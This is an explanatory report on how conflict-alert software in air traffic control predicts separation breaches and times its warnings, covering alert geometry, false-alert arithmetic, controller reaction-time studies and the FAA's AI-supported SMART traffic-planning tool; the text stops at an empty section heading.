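# Displays, Unclear Situations and Conflict-Alert Timing in AI-Supported Air Traffic Control

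## What does a controller do, and where do automated predictions enter the work?

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft a safe distance apart and traffic moving in an orderly flow. They work from the ground, mostly by radio. Each controller, or pair of controllers, is responsible for one block of airspace, called a sector, and the flights inside it. For decades, software has helped them by projecting where aircraft will be and warning them when it predicts that two will come too close. Newer tools also propose solutions, and some use machine learning, which relies on patterns found in past traffic instead of rules written by engineers.

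### One flight through a sector

Suppose an airliner is cruising at 35,000 feet towards the edge of a sector. The controller's screen shows it as a small symbol beside a few lines of text, called the data block, that give the flight's call sign, altitude and speed. Radar measures the aircraft's position, and its transponder (a radio that answers the radar's signals) reports its altitude. Controllers once worked with raw radar returns that a computer overlaid with symbols. The conflict-alert guidelines from EUROCONTROL (2017), the European organisation for the safety of air navigation, describe fully synthetic displays as the norm, so controllers now see an image that software generates from the sensor data.

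That image can lag behind the aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, accounts for this lag in its rules for controllers. Under *Section 5. Radar Separation*, an en route controller may not use the altitude in a data block to judge separation when the position symbol has fallen more than one past position behind the actual radar target.

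Before the flight crosses the boundary, its current controller offers it to the next one, who accepts it, and the pilot changes frequency and calls in. If the two controllers have not coordinated, FAA rules require each to keep aircraft below 60,000 feet at least 2.5 miles from the boundary, so that two aircraft on opposite sides are at least five miles apart.

Now the pilot asks for 37,000 feet. The controller checks which aircraft are at that level or will soon pass through it, and then gives a clearance, which is an instruction or permission such as a new heading or flight level. The pilot repeats it word for word, and the controller listens to this read-back for mistakes. If neither notices a mistake, they have different plans for the same aircraft, and the screen won't show this until the aircraft starts to deviate from the controller's plan.

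If another aircraft is leaving 37,000 feet, the FAA's rules let the controller assign that altitude once the aircraft has clearance to climb or descend and either radar shows it leaving or its pilot reports leaving. In severe turbulence, the controller must wait until the first aircraft is at or passing through another altitude that is far enough away. A busy controller makes many such judgements about where aircraft will be, and the software described below makes predictions of the same kind.

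### The separation minimum

The separation minimum is the smallest distance the rules allow between two aircraft. En route, it is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 metres) vertically. Aircraft need to meet only one of the two, so one airliner may pass directly over another if it is at least 1,000 feet higher.

The required horizontal separation varies with the place and the quality of the surveillance. The FAA's rules require 5 miles en route below 60,000 feet and 10 miles at or above it. Near airports, 3 miles is often enough, for example with a single radar less than 40 miles away, and on final approach the minimum can be as low as 2.5 miles. A small aircraft on an instrument approach directly behind one of the very largest airliners generally needs 8 miles because of the larger aircraft's wake turbulence. Software that warns of a breach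 has to apply the right minimum for the place, the equipment and sometimes the pair of aircraft.

A conflict is a predicted breach of the separation minimum, and a loss of separation is an actual breach. In most cases the aircraft are still far from colliding when separation is lost, but the time left depends on the geometry, which may differ between pairs that look equally close on the screen. Two aircraft flying straight at each other at 450 knots each close 15 nautical miles every minute, so they would cover the five-mile minimum in 20 seconds. An aircraft overtaking another on the same track with a 30-knot advantage would need ten minutes to close the same distance.

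### The picture

Controllers speak of having "the picture". In *Learning to Explain Air Traffic Situation*, Chai, Yoon and Lee (2025) describe it as a mental representation of the traffic that lets a controller focus on the aircraft that matter and filter out the rest. Psychologists use the broader term situation awareness, which means perceiving the traffic, understanding what it means and anticipating what it will do next.

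For example, Chai and colleagues used surveillance data to reconstruct a few minutes of traffic at Incheon airport in South Korea. On the evening of 14 March 2023, several aircraft were approaching one runway from the west, south and east. A flight from the west was taking a long route to join the others until the controller sent it on a direct one, which moved it ahead of another arrival in the landing order. A controller with the picture would have understood from one turning symbol that the landing order had changed and that a flight now had a different aircraft to follow, while an untrained observer would have seen only the turn.

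The controller's picture of the traffic can also be wrong. EUROCONTROL's guidelines cite a human drive for consistency, which makes people notice, attend to and interpret information selectively. A controller who expects an aircraft to level off may not see that it has kept climbing. Even a competent controller looking at the right screen can therefore miss conflicts and departures from clearances. EUROCONTROL gives this as the reason for adding alerting logic that works independently of the controller.

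### Four layers of automated help

Automated predictions enter the work at four distances from the event.

Traffic-flow planning looks furthest ahead, from hours to days. Traffic managers use predictions to compare the number of flights expected to use an airport or sector with the number it can handle, and they delay or reroute some flights if there are too many. They don't consider particular pairs of aircraft at this stage. Controllers notice the traffic managers' work mainly in how full a sector is.

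The conflict probe is a planning tool that searches for conflicts many minutes ahead. It uses flight plans as well as radar tracks, so it can account for a turn that an aircraft has not yet made. Early predictions give the controller a choice of minor corrections, such as a small change of heading, but they are less certain because winds, climb rates and later clearances can make them wrong.

The conflict alert, which European documents call short-term conflict alert, covers the final period before a possible conflict, from tens of seconds to about two minutes. It mostly projects recent movement forward and compares the result with set thresholds. SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European partnership for air traffic research, says that when an alert comes, controllers should immediately assess the situation and take appropriate action. This takes time because the controller has to notice the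 alert, understand it, choose a solution and transmit it, and then the crew has to hear it, reply and manoeuvre. EUROCONTROL draws this as two loosely coupled loops, one on the ground and one in the air, with delays in both. The alert works only for aircraft whose transponders report their altitude.

EUROCONTROL distinguishes the conflict alert from planning aids such as the probe. Planning aids are decision support tools, which serve capacity and efficiency as well as safety and may change how a controller works. The conflict alert is a safety net whose sole purpose is to increase safety, and a sector's capacity should be calculated as if the alert did not exist. Otherwise, extra traffic would use up the safety margin it adds, and controllers would come to depend on a device meant for the conflicts they miss.

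The last safeguard is collision avoidance equipment on board the aircraft. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft and, when a collision threatens within tens of seconds, instructs the pilots directly to climb or descend. Pilots must follow this instruction even if it conflicts with what the controller has just told them. During that time the controller is not directing the aircraft, and may not know this until a pilot reports it.

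### False alerts and nuisance alerts

A false alert is an alert for a conflict that would not have occurred. Suppose a controller has cleared one aircraft to climb to 34,000 feet, beneath another at 35,000. Software that extends the climb in a straight line, without using the assigned level, will predict that the first aircraft will climb through 35,000 feet. The resulting alert is false because the aircraft levels off at 34,000 feet, as cleared.

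A nuisance alert is correct by the system's rules but gives the controller no useful information. Near airports, for instance, the FAA's rules let a controller stop applying the usual separation once one aircraft has crossed the projected course of another, as long as their courses differ by at least 15 degrees and the radar targets will not touch. Software with a fixed three-mile threshold could sound an alert when such a pair came within three miles of each other, even though the controller had planned it.

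False alerts and nuisance alerts call for different repairs. Better prediction removes false alerts; feeding the assigned level into the software would have prevented the level-off alert at 34,000 feet. Better prediction would not help with the crossing pair, because the prediction was right and the software lacked the exception that the controller was using. Some writers would count the level-off alert as a nuisance alert, though, since the software applied its own rules correctly, so one study's rate of "nuisance alerts" may cover events that another study calls false.

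According to EUROCONTROL, a conflict alert is valuable only if nuisance alerts stay below a threshold that suits local needs and the warning leaves enough time to resolve the danger. Earlier warnings make it harder to limit nuisance alerts, because the further ahead the software looks, the more conflicts it predicts that never happen.

### What "AI-supported" means at the end of 2026

The best-known AI tool in air traffic control, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), is separate from the conflict alert. Air Space Intelligence builds it for the FAA, and *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool* (Ryan, 2026) reported that limited use began around Washington on 21 September 2026. SMART draws on roughly 200 sources of data, such as the weather, the paths and flow of traffic, and staffing levels among controllers, to identify congestion early enough for staff to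 consider changing schedules and routes hours or days in advance. FAA staff must review its recommendations, and it does not control aircraft.

On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 US en route centres. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that specialists in Washington analyse the output and send scheduling recommendations to the FAA's national command centre in Warrenton, Virginia. The centre passes them to individual facilities, where managers decide whether to act. Controllers remain responsible for separation. *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool* (Pope, 2026) calls SMART a traffic planning tool. It belongs to the first of the four layers, and a bad recommendation would give a controller too much traffic in a sector, not a wrong warning about two aircraft.

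By then, according to the FAA, SMART had helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. That is fewer than four flights a day over the fifty days since the launch. The figures measure delay and fuel, not separation or controllers' workload.

The dispute over SMART is mostly about how the FAA introduced it. On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the agency to suspend it. In their letter, which Airways Magazine's *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System* details, they asked whether the FAA completed a signed safety risk document and whether it waived or shortened any review to meet the launch date. They also asked which models SMART uses, how the FAA validated their accuracy, and how the system performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. Ryan (2026), in *Lawmakers Seek Pause on FAA AI Tool*, reported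 that April McClain Delaney, who led the group, asked the FAA to explain "who is accountable when something goes wrong".

In NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union says it had no part in designing, testing or implementing SMART and so cannot judge how the tool will affect its members. Dave Riley, a retired controller whom NPR interviewed, was not alarmed, since people will still keep the aircraft apart, but he doubted that the tool would do much about the shortage of thousands of controllers. The airlines' trade association welcomed the tool.

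The FAA responds that people review every recommendation, local managers can decline any of them, and testing, training and assessment continue. *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that Representative Don Beyer said a conversation with the head of the FAA had eased some of his worries. He still signed the letter a week later. The November announcement did not address the lawmakers' questions about testing and training. The lawmakers had also asked about a planned 90-day evaluation. If it began at launch, it would run until 20 December, and the FAA would have decided on national expansion a little over halfway through.

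One question in the letter, which matters well beyond SMART, is whether a controller or traffic specialist can still override a recommendation after a facility's managers have accepted it. Press accounts do not even agree on who makes the first decision. *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control* (Klawans, 2026) relays a description in which controllers may heed or ignore the recommendations, whereas in the FAA's own account, local managers make that choice.

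Learned systems that come closer to the controller's own task are mainly found in research and trials. They include advisers that propose a heading or level to resolve a conflict, and the agents of Britain's Project Bluebird, which handle simulated traffic. The model that Chai and colleagues applied to Incheon is typical of the early stage. They trained it on four months of surveillance data to predict aircraft movements, then identified which aircraft most influenced a given flight's prediction, hoping to point controllers to the ones that need attention. They had not yet tried it with controllers. They also say that the model leaves out weather, procedures and airspace structure, and that nobody fully understands how its "attention" relates to a person's.

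As a result, most measurements of alerts come from older, rule-based systems in daily use, while most measurements of AI advice come from simulations. The same three problems recur in both sets of studies. A display of predictions can mislead or overload the controller who reads it. A situation can become unclear, so that nobody is sure what the system is doing or who should act next. And an alert can be badly timed, coming too late to use, too early to believe, or so often without need that the controller stops expecting it to matter.

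## How does a conflict alert decide when to sound?

A conflict alert uses simple geometry to project where aircraft will be. Choosing how close is too close and how much warning to give is harder, and each air traffic control provider does this for its own airspace. EUROCONTROL (2009), a guide for the engineers who build and tune these systems, recommends values for the settings and describes a reference system with the steps that all such alerts share. EUROCONTROL issued newer guidelines in 2017, so the 2009 values show the usual scale of the settings, not what any one centre uses today.

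### The calculation

A program called a tracker combines successive radar positions into a track, an estimate of an aircraft's position and its speed in each direction, including vertically. The conflict alert receives updated tracks every few seconds. A coarse filter first discards pairs of aircraft that could not come into conflict within about two minutes. For the remaining pairs, the software extends each track in a straight line at constant speed and calculates when the two aircraft will be closest.

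Let r be the position of the second aircraft relative to the first, and w its velocity relative to the first. If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, their relative position after a time t is r + wt. The distance between them is smallest when

t = −(r·w) / |w|²

The dot product r·w is the product of the two eastward parts plus the product of the two northward parts. It is negative when the aircraft are converging, which makes t positive. If t is negative, the closest approach has already passed.

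Suppose two aircraft at the same level each fly 8 nautical miles a minute (480 knots), the first east and the second north. The second starts 40 miles east and 36 miles south of the first. Then r = (40, −36) and w = (0, 8) − (8, 0) = (−8, 8). The dot product is −320 − 288 = −608, and |w|² is 64 + 64 = 128, so the closest approach comes after 608/128 = 4.75 minutes. At that moment the second aircraft is 2 miles east and 2 miles north of the first, or about 2.8 miles away.

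The aircraft lose separation a little before their closest approach. If s is the time in minutes before or after the closest approach, the square of the distance is 8 + 128s². It equals 25, the square of the five-mile minimum, when s is 0.36 minutes, or about 22 seconds. Separation therefore falls below 5 miles about 263 seconds from now. With a look-ahead time of 120 seconds, the alert sounds 120 seconds before the breach, or about 143 seconds from now. It sounds then because the predicted breach has come within the look-ahead time, not because either aircraft has changed course or speed.

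### Height, and the decision to alert

The software makes a similar calculation for height. It predicts a conflict only if the period when the aircraft will be too close horizontally overlaps with the period when they will be too close vertically. The time to the conflict is the time until that overlap begins.

Once the software predicts a conflict, it moves to alert confirmation, the stage whose design and tuning EUROCONTROL believes can affect performance most. If the predicted breach is less than 35 to 50 seconds away, the alert sounds at once. Otherwise the software typically requires the same prediction in two or three of the last four or five cycles, because an aircraft that is halfway through a turn or has a jumpy radar track can seem for a cycle or two to be heading straight for another. The software then waits until the breach is within the warning time, for which EUROCONTROL recommends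 50 to 90 seconds en route. Some systems also simulate an ordinary turn or level-off and hold the alert back while such a manoeuvre would still solve the problem, so the alert can wait longer when one aircraft is slowly overtaking another than when they are meeting head-on.

Such a system therefore has two time limits. It may predict conflicts 80 to 120 seconds ahead but warn only when they are 50 to 90 seconds away, which leaves time for repeated predictions to accumulate. The worked example uses one limit for both, as some simpler systems do.

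The distances that trigger an alert are also smaller than the separation minimums. For average to busy en route airspace, EUROCONTROL recommends a horizontal threshold of 2.5 to 4.5 miles, where the minimum is 5, and a vertical threshold of 500 to 750 feet, where the minimum is 1,000. Two aircraft can therefore lose separation without setting off the alert. EUROCONTROL accepts this because aircraft seldom fly perfectly straight. Two that appear to be converging may pass well apart if one is turning slowly away, and a wide threshold would trigger alerts for many such pairs.

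### Why not look further ahead?

A small error in an aircraft's estimated course causes a position error that grows with distance. If the software's estimate is wrong by 2 degrees, the predicted position shifts sideways by about 3.5% of the distance flown. At 8 miles a minute, that is about 0.6 miles after two minutes and 2.8 miles after ten, which is more than half the separation minimum.

If the same error puts the northbound aircraft in the worked example 2 degrees to the left or right of its estimated course, the closest approach becomes 1.9 or 3.8 miles instead of 2.8. With a threshold of 3.5 miles, the software should alert at 1.9 miles but not at 3.8, yet the two tracks would look almost identical on a controller's screen.

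EUROCONTROL separates two sources of error. Radar and trackers measure the current state of aircraft imperfectly, and aircraft do not keep flying in a straight line. Better tracking reduces only the measurement error.

A Delft University of Technology study, *Aircraft conflict detection methods*, measured how far ahead straight-line projection remains useful. It tested different look-ahead times on recorded flights in a traffic simulator. Controllers had already removed most of the conflicts from the recorded traffic, so the study shifted flights in time to counteract this. Looking beyond 120 seconds brought no benefit under lenient scoring, and no look-ahead time was effective under strict scoring. Results were better for aircraft in cruise, where the useful limits were 300 seconds under lenient scoring and 180 seconds under strict scoring. Denser traffic made detection worse.

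A limit of about two minutes is therefore reasonable for straight-line projection across all phases of flight, though cautious for aircraft in cruise.

### Hits, misses and rare events

Detection theory, which engineers and psychologists use to study alarms, sorts the outcomes into four groups. An alert for a real conflict is a hit, and silence before one is a miss. An alert for a harmless pair of aircraft is a false alarm, called a false alert in air traffic control, and silence for a harmless pair is a correct rejection. With the same information, widening the threshold produces more hits but also more false alarms, so a system needs better information to improve one without worsening the other.

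Because real conflicts are rare, most alerts can be false even when the software classifies nearly all pairs of aircraft correctly. For illustration, suppose that 10 out of 10,000 pairs are in real conflict, and that the software detects 95% of real conflicts and gives a false alarm for 0.5% of harmless pairs. On average, it will produce 9.5 true alerts and about 50 false ones. Only about 16% of its alerts are true, although it classifies more than 99% of all pairs correctly.

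Better detection would hardly help. Even if the software caught every conflict, only about 17% of its alerts would be true. To make half of the alerts true at 95% detection, engineers would have to cut false alarms from 5 to about 1 in every 1,000 harmless aircraft pairs.

Published "false-alert rates" can be confusing for this reason. In the example, 0.5% of harmless pairs trigger an alert, but 84% of the alerts are false. Studies of air traffic alerts usually report the second kind of figure, which depends on how many real conflicts the traffic contains. If 1,000 of the 10,000 pairs were real conflicts, the same software would produce 950 true alerts and 45 false ones, so fewer than 5% of its alerts would be false.

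EUROCONTROL wants an alert to meet two goals, giving adequate warning of every conflict and keeping nuisance alerts few, and it ranks the first higher. How many nuisance alerts a provider can accept depends partly on how controllers respond to them.

### What the settings change

EUROCONTROL's PASS project tested the trade-off by simulation. *Model-based performance evaluation of STCA and ACAS operations* (Drévillon and Raynaud, 2010) describes how the team analysed about 110,000 close encounters from European radar recordings and built a model that generates artificial encounters with similar properties. The team then ran hundreds of thousands of these through different versions of the alert, with simulated controllers and pilots responding. The alert settings covered the range the team had found in European centres.

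The table applies the five en route settings to the worked encounter. The times are illustrative and assume straight-line projection, without the extra filters some systems have.

| Horizontal threshold | Warning time | Alert sounds after | Time left until separation falls below 5 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 miles | 120 seconds | 143 seconds | 120 seconds |
| 4.9 miles | 90 seconds | 174 seconds | 89 seconds |
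| 4.9 miles | 70 seconds | 194 seconds | 69 seconds |
| 3.7 miles | 55 seconds | 217 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 2.5 miles | 55 seconds | no alert | – |

The last setting produces no alert because the aircraft pass 2.8 miles apart, outside its threshold. A provider that wants the alert to preserve separation would call this a miss, but one that wants it only to help prevent collisions could call it a correct rejection. Drévillon and Raynaud also draw this distinction, and their definition of a nuisance alert depends on the provider's purpose. A provider concerned mainly with collisions may count an alert as a nuisance unless the aircraft would have come within half the separation minimum. A provider that wants to protect separation may count an alert as a nuisance only if the aircraft would have stayed separated.

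Across the en route simulations, alert frequency varied about fiftyfold, from one in roughly 1,400 flight hours to one in 30. Every setting produced about one alert per 11,000 flight hours for the most dangerous encounters, in which the aircraft would come within a fifth of the minimum separation. The settings differed mainly in how often they alerted for mild breaches and for pairs that would have stayed separated.

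The quietest settings alerted in the worst cases, but often late, so they are not necessarily the best. When the simulated controllers responded to an alert by turning an aircraft, the three settings with the longest warning times cut the number of breaches in which separation fell below half the minimum by a factor of at least five, but the two with 55 seconds of warning did not. These results depend on modelled reaction times, so they are better evidence of the direction of the trade-off than of how many breaches a real centre would prevent.

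The quality of the radar data mattered much less than the settings, changing the number of alerts by a factor of 1.6 at most.

### What cleared levels and planned turns add

Intent data describes what an aircraft is supposed to do next. The most useful item is often the cleared level, the altitude the controller has assigned. In the earlier example, an aircraft is climbing to 34,000 feet beneath another at 35,000. If it is passing 32,000 feet and climbing at 2,000 feet a minute, and the vertical threshold is 750 feet, straight-line projection puts it within 750 feet of the other aircraft in about 68 seconds. If the two are also close horizontally at that time, the alert may sound unless the software uses the cleared level.

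EUROCONTROL says that using cleared levels can reduce the number of alerts by up to 90%, depending on the traffic and the settings. A provider can give up part of this reduction and widen the thresholds to warn earlier about the remaining conflicts. In one set of PASS simulations, the version that used cleared levels gave a quarter as many alerts as the version that didn't, for aircraft pairs that would have stayed separated.

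Using the cleared level delays the alert when a pilot climbs through that level. In the example, software without the cleared level could warn more than a minute before the vertical breach. Software that uses it gives no alert until the aircraft passes 34,000 feet, when vertical separation is already falling below 1,000 feet and is less than eight seconds from the 750-foot threshold. A controller who enters the wrong level, or forgets to update it, can delay a needed alert in the same way.

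For these reasons, EUROCONTROL does not recommend for or against using cleared levels. It sees more promise in the level the pilots have selected, which many aircraft transmit. If the pilots misheard a clearance, their selected level would differ from the one the controller had entered, which would reveal the error before the aircraft reached the wrong altitude.

Turns matter most near airports, where aircraft make large ones just before their final approach. T-TSAFE, a prototype alert that NASA built for this airspace, predicts each flight's path from its flight plan, the usual arrival and departure routes, published altitude restrictions and any levels that controllers have entered. The alert already in service in the United States projects each aircraft's path in a straight line, looks 40 seconds ahead and uses thresholds between 0.5 and 1.2 miles.

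Tang's *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace* reports false-alert rates of 8% for the prototype and 85% for the existing system, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different traffic. The 8% comes from twelve 40-minute simulation runs in which recently retired controllers directed approaches to Los Angeles. The experimenters deliberately created conflicts, for instance by making aircraft break their clearances, and quirks of the simulator added more. As the rare-event arithmetic shows, the share of alerts that are false falls when there are many real conflicts, so the prototype's rate would probably be higher in ordinary traffic.

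The 85% comes from one day of real traffic at Dallas/Fort Worth in July 2014, with a margin of 11 percentage points either way. The existing system gave 39 alerts between tracked flights where at least one aircraft was using one of the two major airports, and Tang judged 33 of them false. T-TSAFE also gave 26 of these false alerts when it used straight-line projection, but not when it used intent data, which is the clearest evidence for intent data. In 12 of the 26, the straight line crossed a final approach path that the aircraft was about to join, and in the other 14 it passed through an altitude restriction.

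T-TSAFE also gave unneeded alerts on that day. It produced 44 alerts involving the major airports, using larger thresholds than the existing system and a somewhat different mix of flights. According to Tang, 16 of these would not have occurred with fuller intent data, and at least seven others came from inaccurate predictions. The recordings did not show which arrivals were flying visual approaches, so Tang treated all arrivals as visual approaches and warns that false-alert rates from these data may not reflect the system's actual performance. The Dallas data show that intent data removes one common kind of false alert, but they do not establish the prototype's overall false-alert rate in real traffic.

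In the Los Angeles simulations, T-TSAFE's alerts came an average of 45 seconds before a loss of separation, but about a fifth gave less than 10 seconds' warning. Tang reports about 30 seconds' warning and 10% false alerts for an earlier version in *Conflict Alerts for Aircraft Conducting Visual Approaches*.

### What learned prediction changes, and what it cannot

A machine-learning model can also replace the straight line. It can learn from past flights where aircraft usually turn, climb and level off, even when nobody has entered their intentions. *FlowATC* (Petit, Torun and Brusset, 2026) trained a model on 1.15 million short stretches of flight over the San Francisco Bay Area. The model had no charts or route names, but the paths it generated reproduced the shape of a published departure route from San Francisco airport. Its errors still grew with time, but gradually.

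The model can also generate many possible paths for the same aircraft, which software could use to estimate the probability of a conflict instead of a single yes or no. If two aircraft came too close in 30 out of 100 sampled futures, the estimated risk would be 30%. Petit and colleagues propose their predictions as an input to this kind of estimate. Someone would still have to choose the probability at which the alert sounds, and a lower threshold would cause more false alarms.

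Learned models also depend on the place and conditions they were trained for. *ASCENT* (2026) predicts several possible paths for each aircraft around airfields without a control tower, fast enough for real-time use. It learns features such as the runway's location only implicitly, so it needs further training to work well at another airport. It also does not account for weather. In *Conditioning Aircraft Trajectory Prediction on Meteorological Data* (2026), researchers in Britain's Project Bluebird work on including weather in such predictions.

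Training data is another difficulty, because recorded flights show what happened after controllers had kept the aircraft apart. A model trained on these flights may predict that one of two converging aircraft will turn away, because in the past a controller usually told it to. This may be a good prediction of traffic, but an alert has to show what will happen if the controller does nothing. The model may also give little weight to the chance that a pilot will mistakenly climb through the assigned level, since nearly all aircraft in past traffic levelled off where they should have. Such mistakes are among the events that the alert is meant to catch.

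No prediction method can warn of a manoeuvre before there is any sign of it. EUROCONTROL defines an encounter's maximum warning time as the longest warning possible, measured from the last change of course or height that the software could not have foreseen. If an aircraft suddenly leaves its level 25 seconds before the danger point, the controller gets at most 25 seconds' warning, even if 45 would have been adequate. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026) describes a related limit in a system that automatically moves other traffic out of the way of a priority flight. In 6.5% of cases, the system's instructions came less than 35 seconds before the predicted conflict because the priority flight had declared its path too late for earlier instructions.

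## How much time does a controller need, and when is an alert too late or too early?

The warning time has to cover every step from when the controller notices the alert to when an aircraft starts to turn, climb or descend, including finding the two aircraft and hearing the pilot's read-back. Researchers have timed parts of this sequence, mostly in simulations with older, rule-based alerts.

### Noticing the alert and finding the aircraft

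Ireland, Denmark, Sweden, Austria and Croatia share an air traffic system, COOPANS, that plays the same four beeps for three dangers: a conflict, an aircraft that is too low, and an aircraft about to enter restricted airspace. *The Impact of Alerting Design on Air Traffic Controllers’ Response* (Kearney, Li and Lin, 2016) compared the beeps with "semantic alerts", which name the problem. For a conflict, a computer voice said "conflict" twice between two beeps.

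Of the 77 Irish controllers who took part, 38 heard the beeps and 39 heard the spoken alerts. Each looked at a still radar picture with 18 aircraft and marked the ones that had caused the alert. The table gives the average times for the conflict alert.

| Experience | Beeps only | Spoken "conflict" |
|---|---|---|
| Novices (less than ten years) | 4.87 seconds | 2.46 seconds |
| Experts (more than ten years) | 5.41 seconds | 2.65 seconds |
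| All | 5.18 seconds | 2.56 seconds |

The difference between novices and experts was not statistically significant. The spoken word saved less time for the other two dangers, about 0.4 seconds for restricted airspace and 0.9 seconds for low altitude. Kearney and colleagues point out that the screen already labels those two alerts in writing but not the conflict alert, and that a conflict involves two aircraft instead of one. A written label on the conflict alert might therefore save some of the time that the spoken word saves.

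These are probably best-case times, because the controllers were waiting for the sound, had no traffic to handle and did not have to solve the conflict. The paper concludes that spoken alerts also help controllers understand the situation and anticipate what comes next, but the experiment measured only how quickly they marked the right aircraft. COOPANS gives 90 seconds' warning of a conflict, so a saving of 2.6 seconds is useful but small.

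### Judging a proposed solution

In the early 1990s the FAA was developing the Conflict Resolution Advisory, a program that displayed one suggested manoeuvre beneath each conflict alert, such as a 30-degree right turn for one of the aircraft. Its designers had to know how long controllers and pilots would take to respond, because a turn that solves a conflict now may not solve it 40 seconds later.

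*Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory Prototype* (Cardosi, Warner and colleagues, 1992) describes a two-week simulation in 1991 with controllers from the Fort Worth en route centre. In the first week, three controllers could use or ignore the system's suggestions. They used them 16 times in about 300 alerts, and the 14 responses that the team could time averaged 18.4 seconds. In the second week, three other controllers had to read each suggestion aloud and say whether it was acceptable. The 85 timed acceptances took 12.7 seconds on average, and 95% came within 26 seconds.

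In *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (1992), Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues repeated the test with improved software and eight controllers, again from Fort Worth. Over about 68 hours of simulated traffic, the controllers received 1,411 alerts and judged 258 suggestions. The team timed 156 acceptances, which took 17.7 seconds on average and ranged from 3 to 71 seconds. Ninety-five per cent came within 30 seconds.

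The slower group also made fewer mistakes. Controllers misread about 16% of the suggestions they judged in 1991, for example by naming the wrong aircraft or reading "right 40" as "left 30", but only 2% in 1992. Heavier traffic probably slowed the second group too. The software probably did as well, because it often had no solution to offer, which gave controllers less reason to look at the list promptly. After the 1991 test, the designers had raised the delay the program allowed for from 24 to 40 seconds, which ruled out manoeuvres that would work only if the pilot began them sooner. The share of alerts for which controllers reported no available solution rose from 11% in 1991 to 28% in 1992, although the 1992 traffic also contained more uncontrolled aircraft, for which the program could give no advice.

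The averages include the time controllers spent reading the suggestion aloud, which nobody would do at work, so they overstate how long it takes to accept one. But they understate the time a controller may need in other cases, because the teams timed only accepted suggestions. A controller who rejects the advice, or has none, must think of a solution alone, and neither team timed that.

### Adding up the response

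For the remaining stages, the team used recordings of 80 real calls in which US en route controllers told pilots to manoeuvre to avoid traffic. The exchanges lasted 10.9 seconds on average, from the start of the controller's call to the end of a correct read-back. Of these exchanges, 95% ended within 22.5 seconds, and the longest took 40 seconds. The team assumed that the pilot starts to move the controls by the end of the read-back.

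Cardosi and colleagues estimated the total time by adding every controller time to every radio time, because adding only the two slowest times would assume that a slow controller response always comes with a slow pilot response. With the 1992 data, the sums averaged 28.6 seconds, and 95% were 49 seconds or less. With the 1991 data, the average was 23.6 seconds, and 95% were 40 seconds or less. This method assumes that the two delays are unrelated. But a busy period can slow the controller and crowd the radio frequency at the same time, so long totals may be more common than they are in these sums.

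The aircraft also needs time to turn or climb. At 480 knots and a 25-degree bank, an airliner turns about 1 degree a second, so a 30-degree turn takes about 28 seconds. An aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet a minute takes 30 seconds to gain 1,000 feet.

The next table applies these delays to the example from the previous section, in which two aircraft would pass 2.8 miles apart if nobody acted. The eastbound aircraft now turns 30 degrees to the right to pass further behind the northbound one. The warning times come from the different alert settings.

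| Warning before separation falls below 5 miles | Closest approach after a 29-second response | Closest approach after a 49-second response |
|---|---|---|
| 120 seconds | 7.5 miles | 6.5 miles |
| 89 seconds | 6.0 miles | 5.0 miles |
| 69 seconds | 5.0 miles | 4.0 miles |
| 46 seconds | 3.9 miles | 3.1 miles |

To keep the aircraft 5 miles apart, the pilot has to begin this turn about 40 seconds before the predicted breach. An average response therefore needs about 69 seconds of warning, and a slow one about 89. EUROCONTROL recommends 50 to 90 seconds, but in this encounter only warnings in the upper half of that range are long enough for an average response, and only those at the very top are long enough for a slow one. Other encounters need more or less warning, and a sharper turn, or a turn by both aircraft, would reduce the warning needed.

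### Too late

With 46 seconds' warning and a slow response, the pilot in the example starts to turn 3 seconds after separation is lost. The turn adds only 0.3 miles to the distance at closest approach. An alert this late can no longer preserve the separation minimum, though it can still help prevent a collision.

In 1992, 156 of the 1,411 alerts also came too late for the advisory program to display a manoeuvre, because the aircraft had already lost separation or would lose it before any solution could work. In about 5% of alerts, the message disappeared or timed out before the controller could read it. The program showed each suggestion for at most 24 seconds, and controllers complained that this was too short when several conflicts were on the screen.

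A controller gets less warning than the look-ahead time if the software waits to confirm its prediction. In an example from an FAA document on conflict-alert settings for terminal airspace, the busy area around airports, the software looked 40 seconds ahead but waited for two radar scans before it displayed an alert. With the usual airport radar, the controller got 32 seconds' warning. When that radar failed and a sector switched to a slower long-range one, the two scans took 24 seconds, so the controller got only 16 seconds' warning.

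### Too early

An early alert is less likely to be right, and it can also interrupt more urgent work. The FAA-funded *Signal Design Handbook* (Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin, 2025) describes a "resumption lag", the time people need after an interruption to gather their thoughts and return to what they were doing. A controller who stops in the middle of coordinating a handover loses this time even if the alert is false.

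A controller may also have dealt with the problem already. They may plan to turn an aircraft after it passes a certain point, or may have just given the instruction, while the software still projects the old path. An alert at that moment is a nuisance alert. If the software had waited longer, the turn would have been visible on radar and there might have been no alert.

An early reminder is also easy to forget. The handbook cites an experiment by Loft, Smith and Bhaskara in which people handling simulated traffic had to remember to treat certain aircraft differently. They forgot fewer of these aircraft when a signal flashed as one was present, while a memory aid that did not indicate when to act made no difference. Ruskin and Clebone Ruskin report that briefly delaying less reliable, low-priority signals improved people's performance, though that finding comes from outside aviation.

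These problems are a reason to present early predictions differently, as something to consider when there is time, rather than to rule out long look-ahead times. European centres have a tool for the gap between the conflict alert and the conflict probe, which looks up to five to eight minutes ahead. According to *Human Factors Analysis of the Impact of Providing Probabilistic Risk Information* (Humm and Abate, 2022), it shows the controller whether the current clearance will lead to a breach, early enough that a small correction can prevent it.

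### The FAA's test of a shorter look-ahead time

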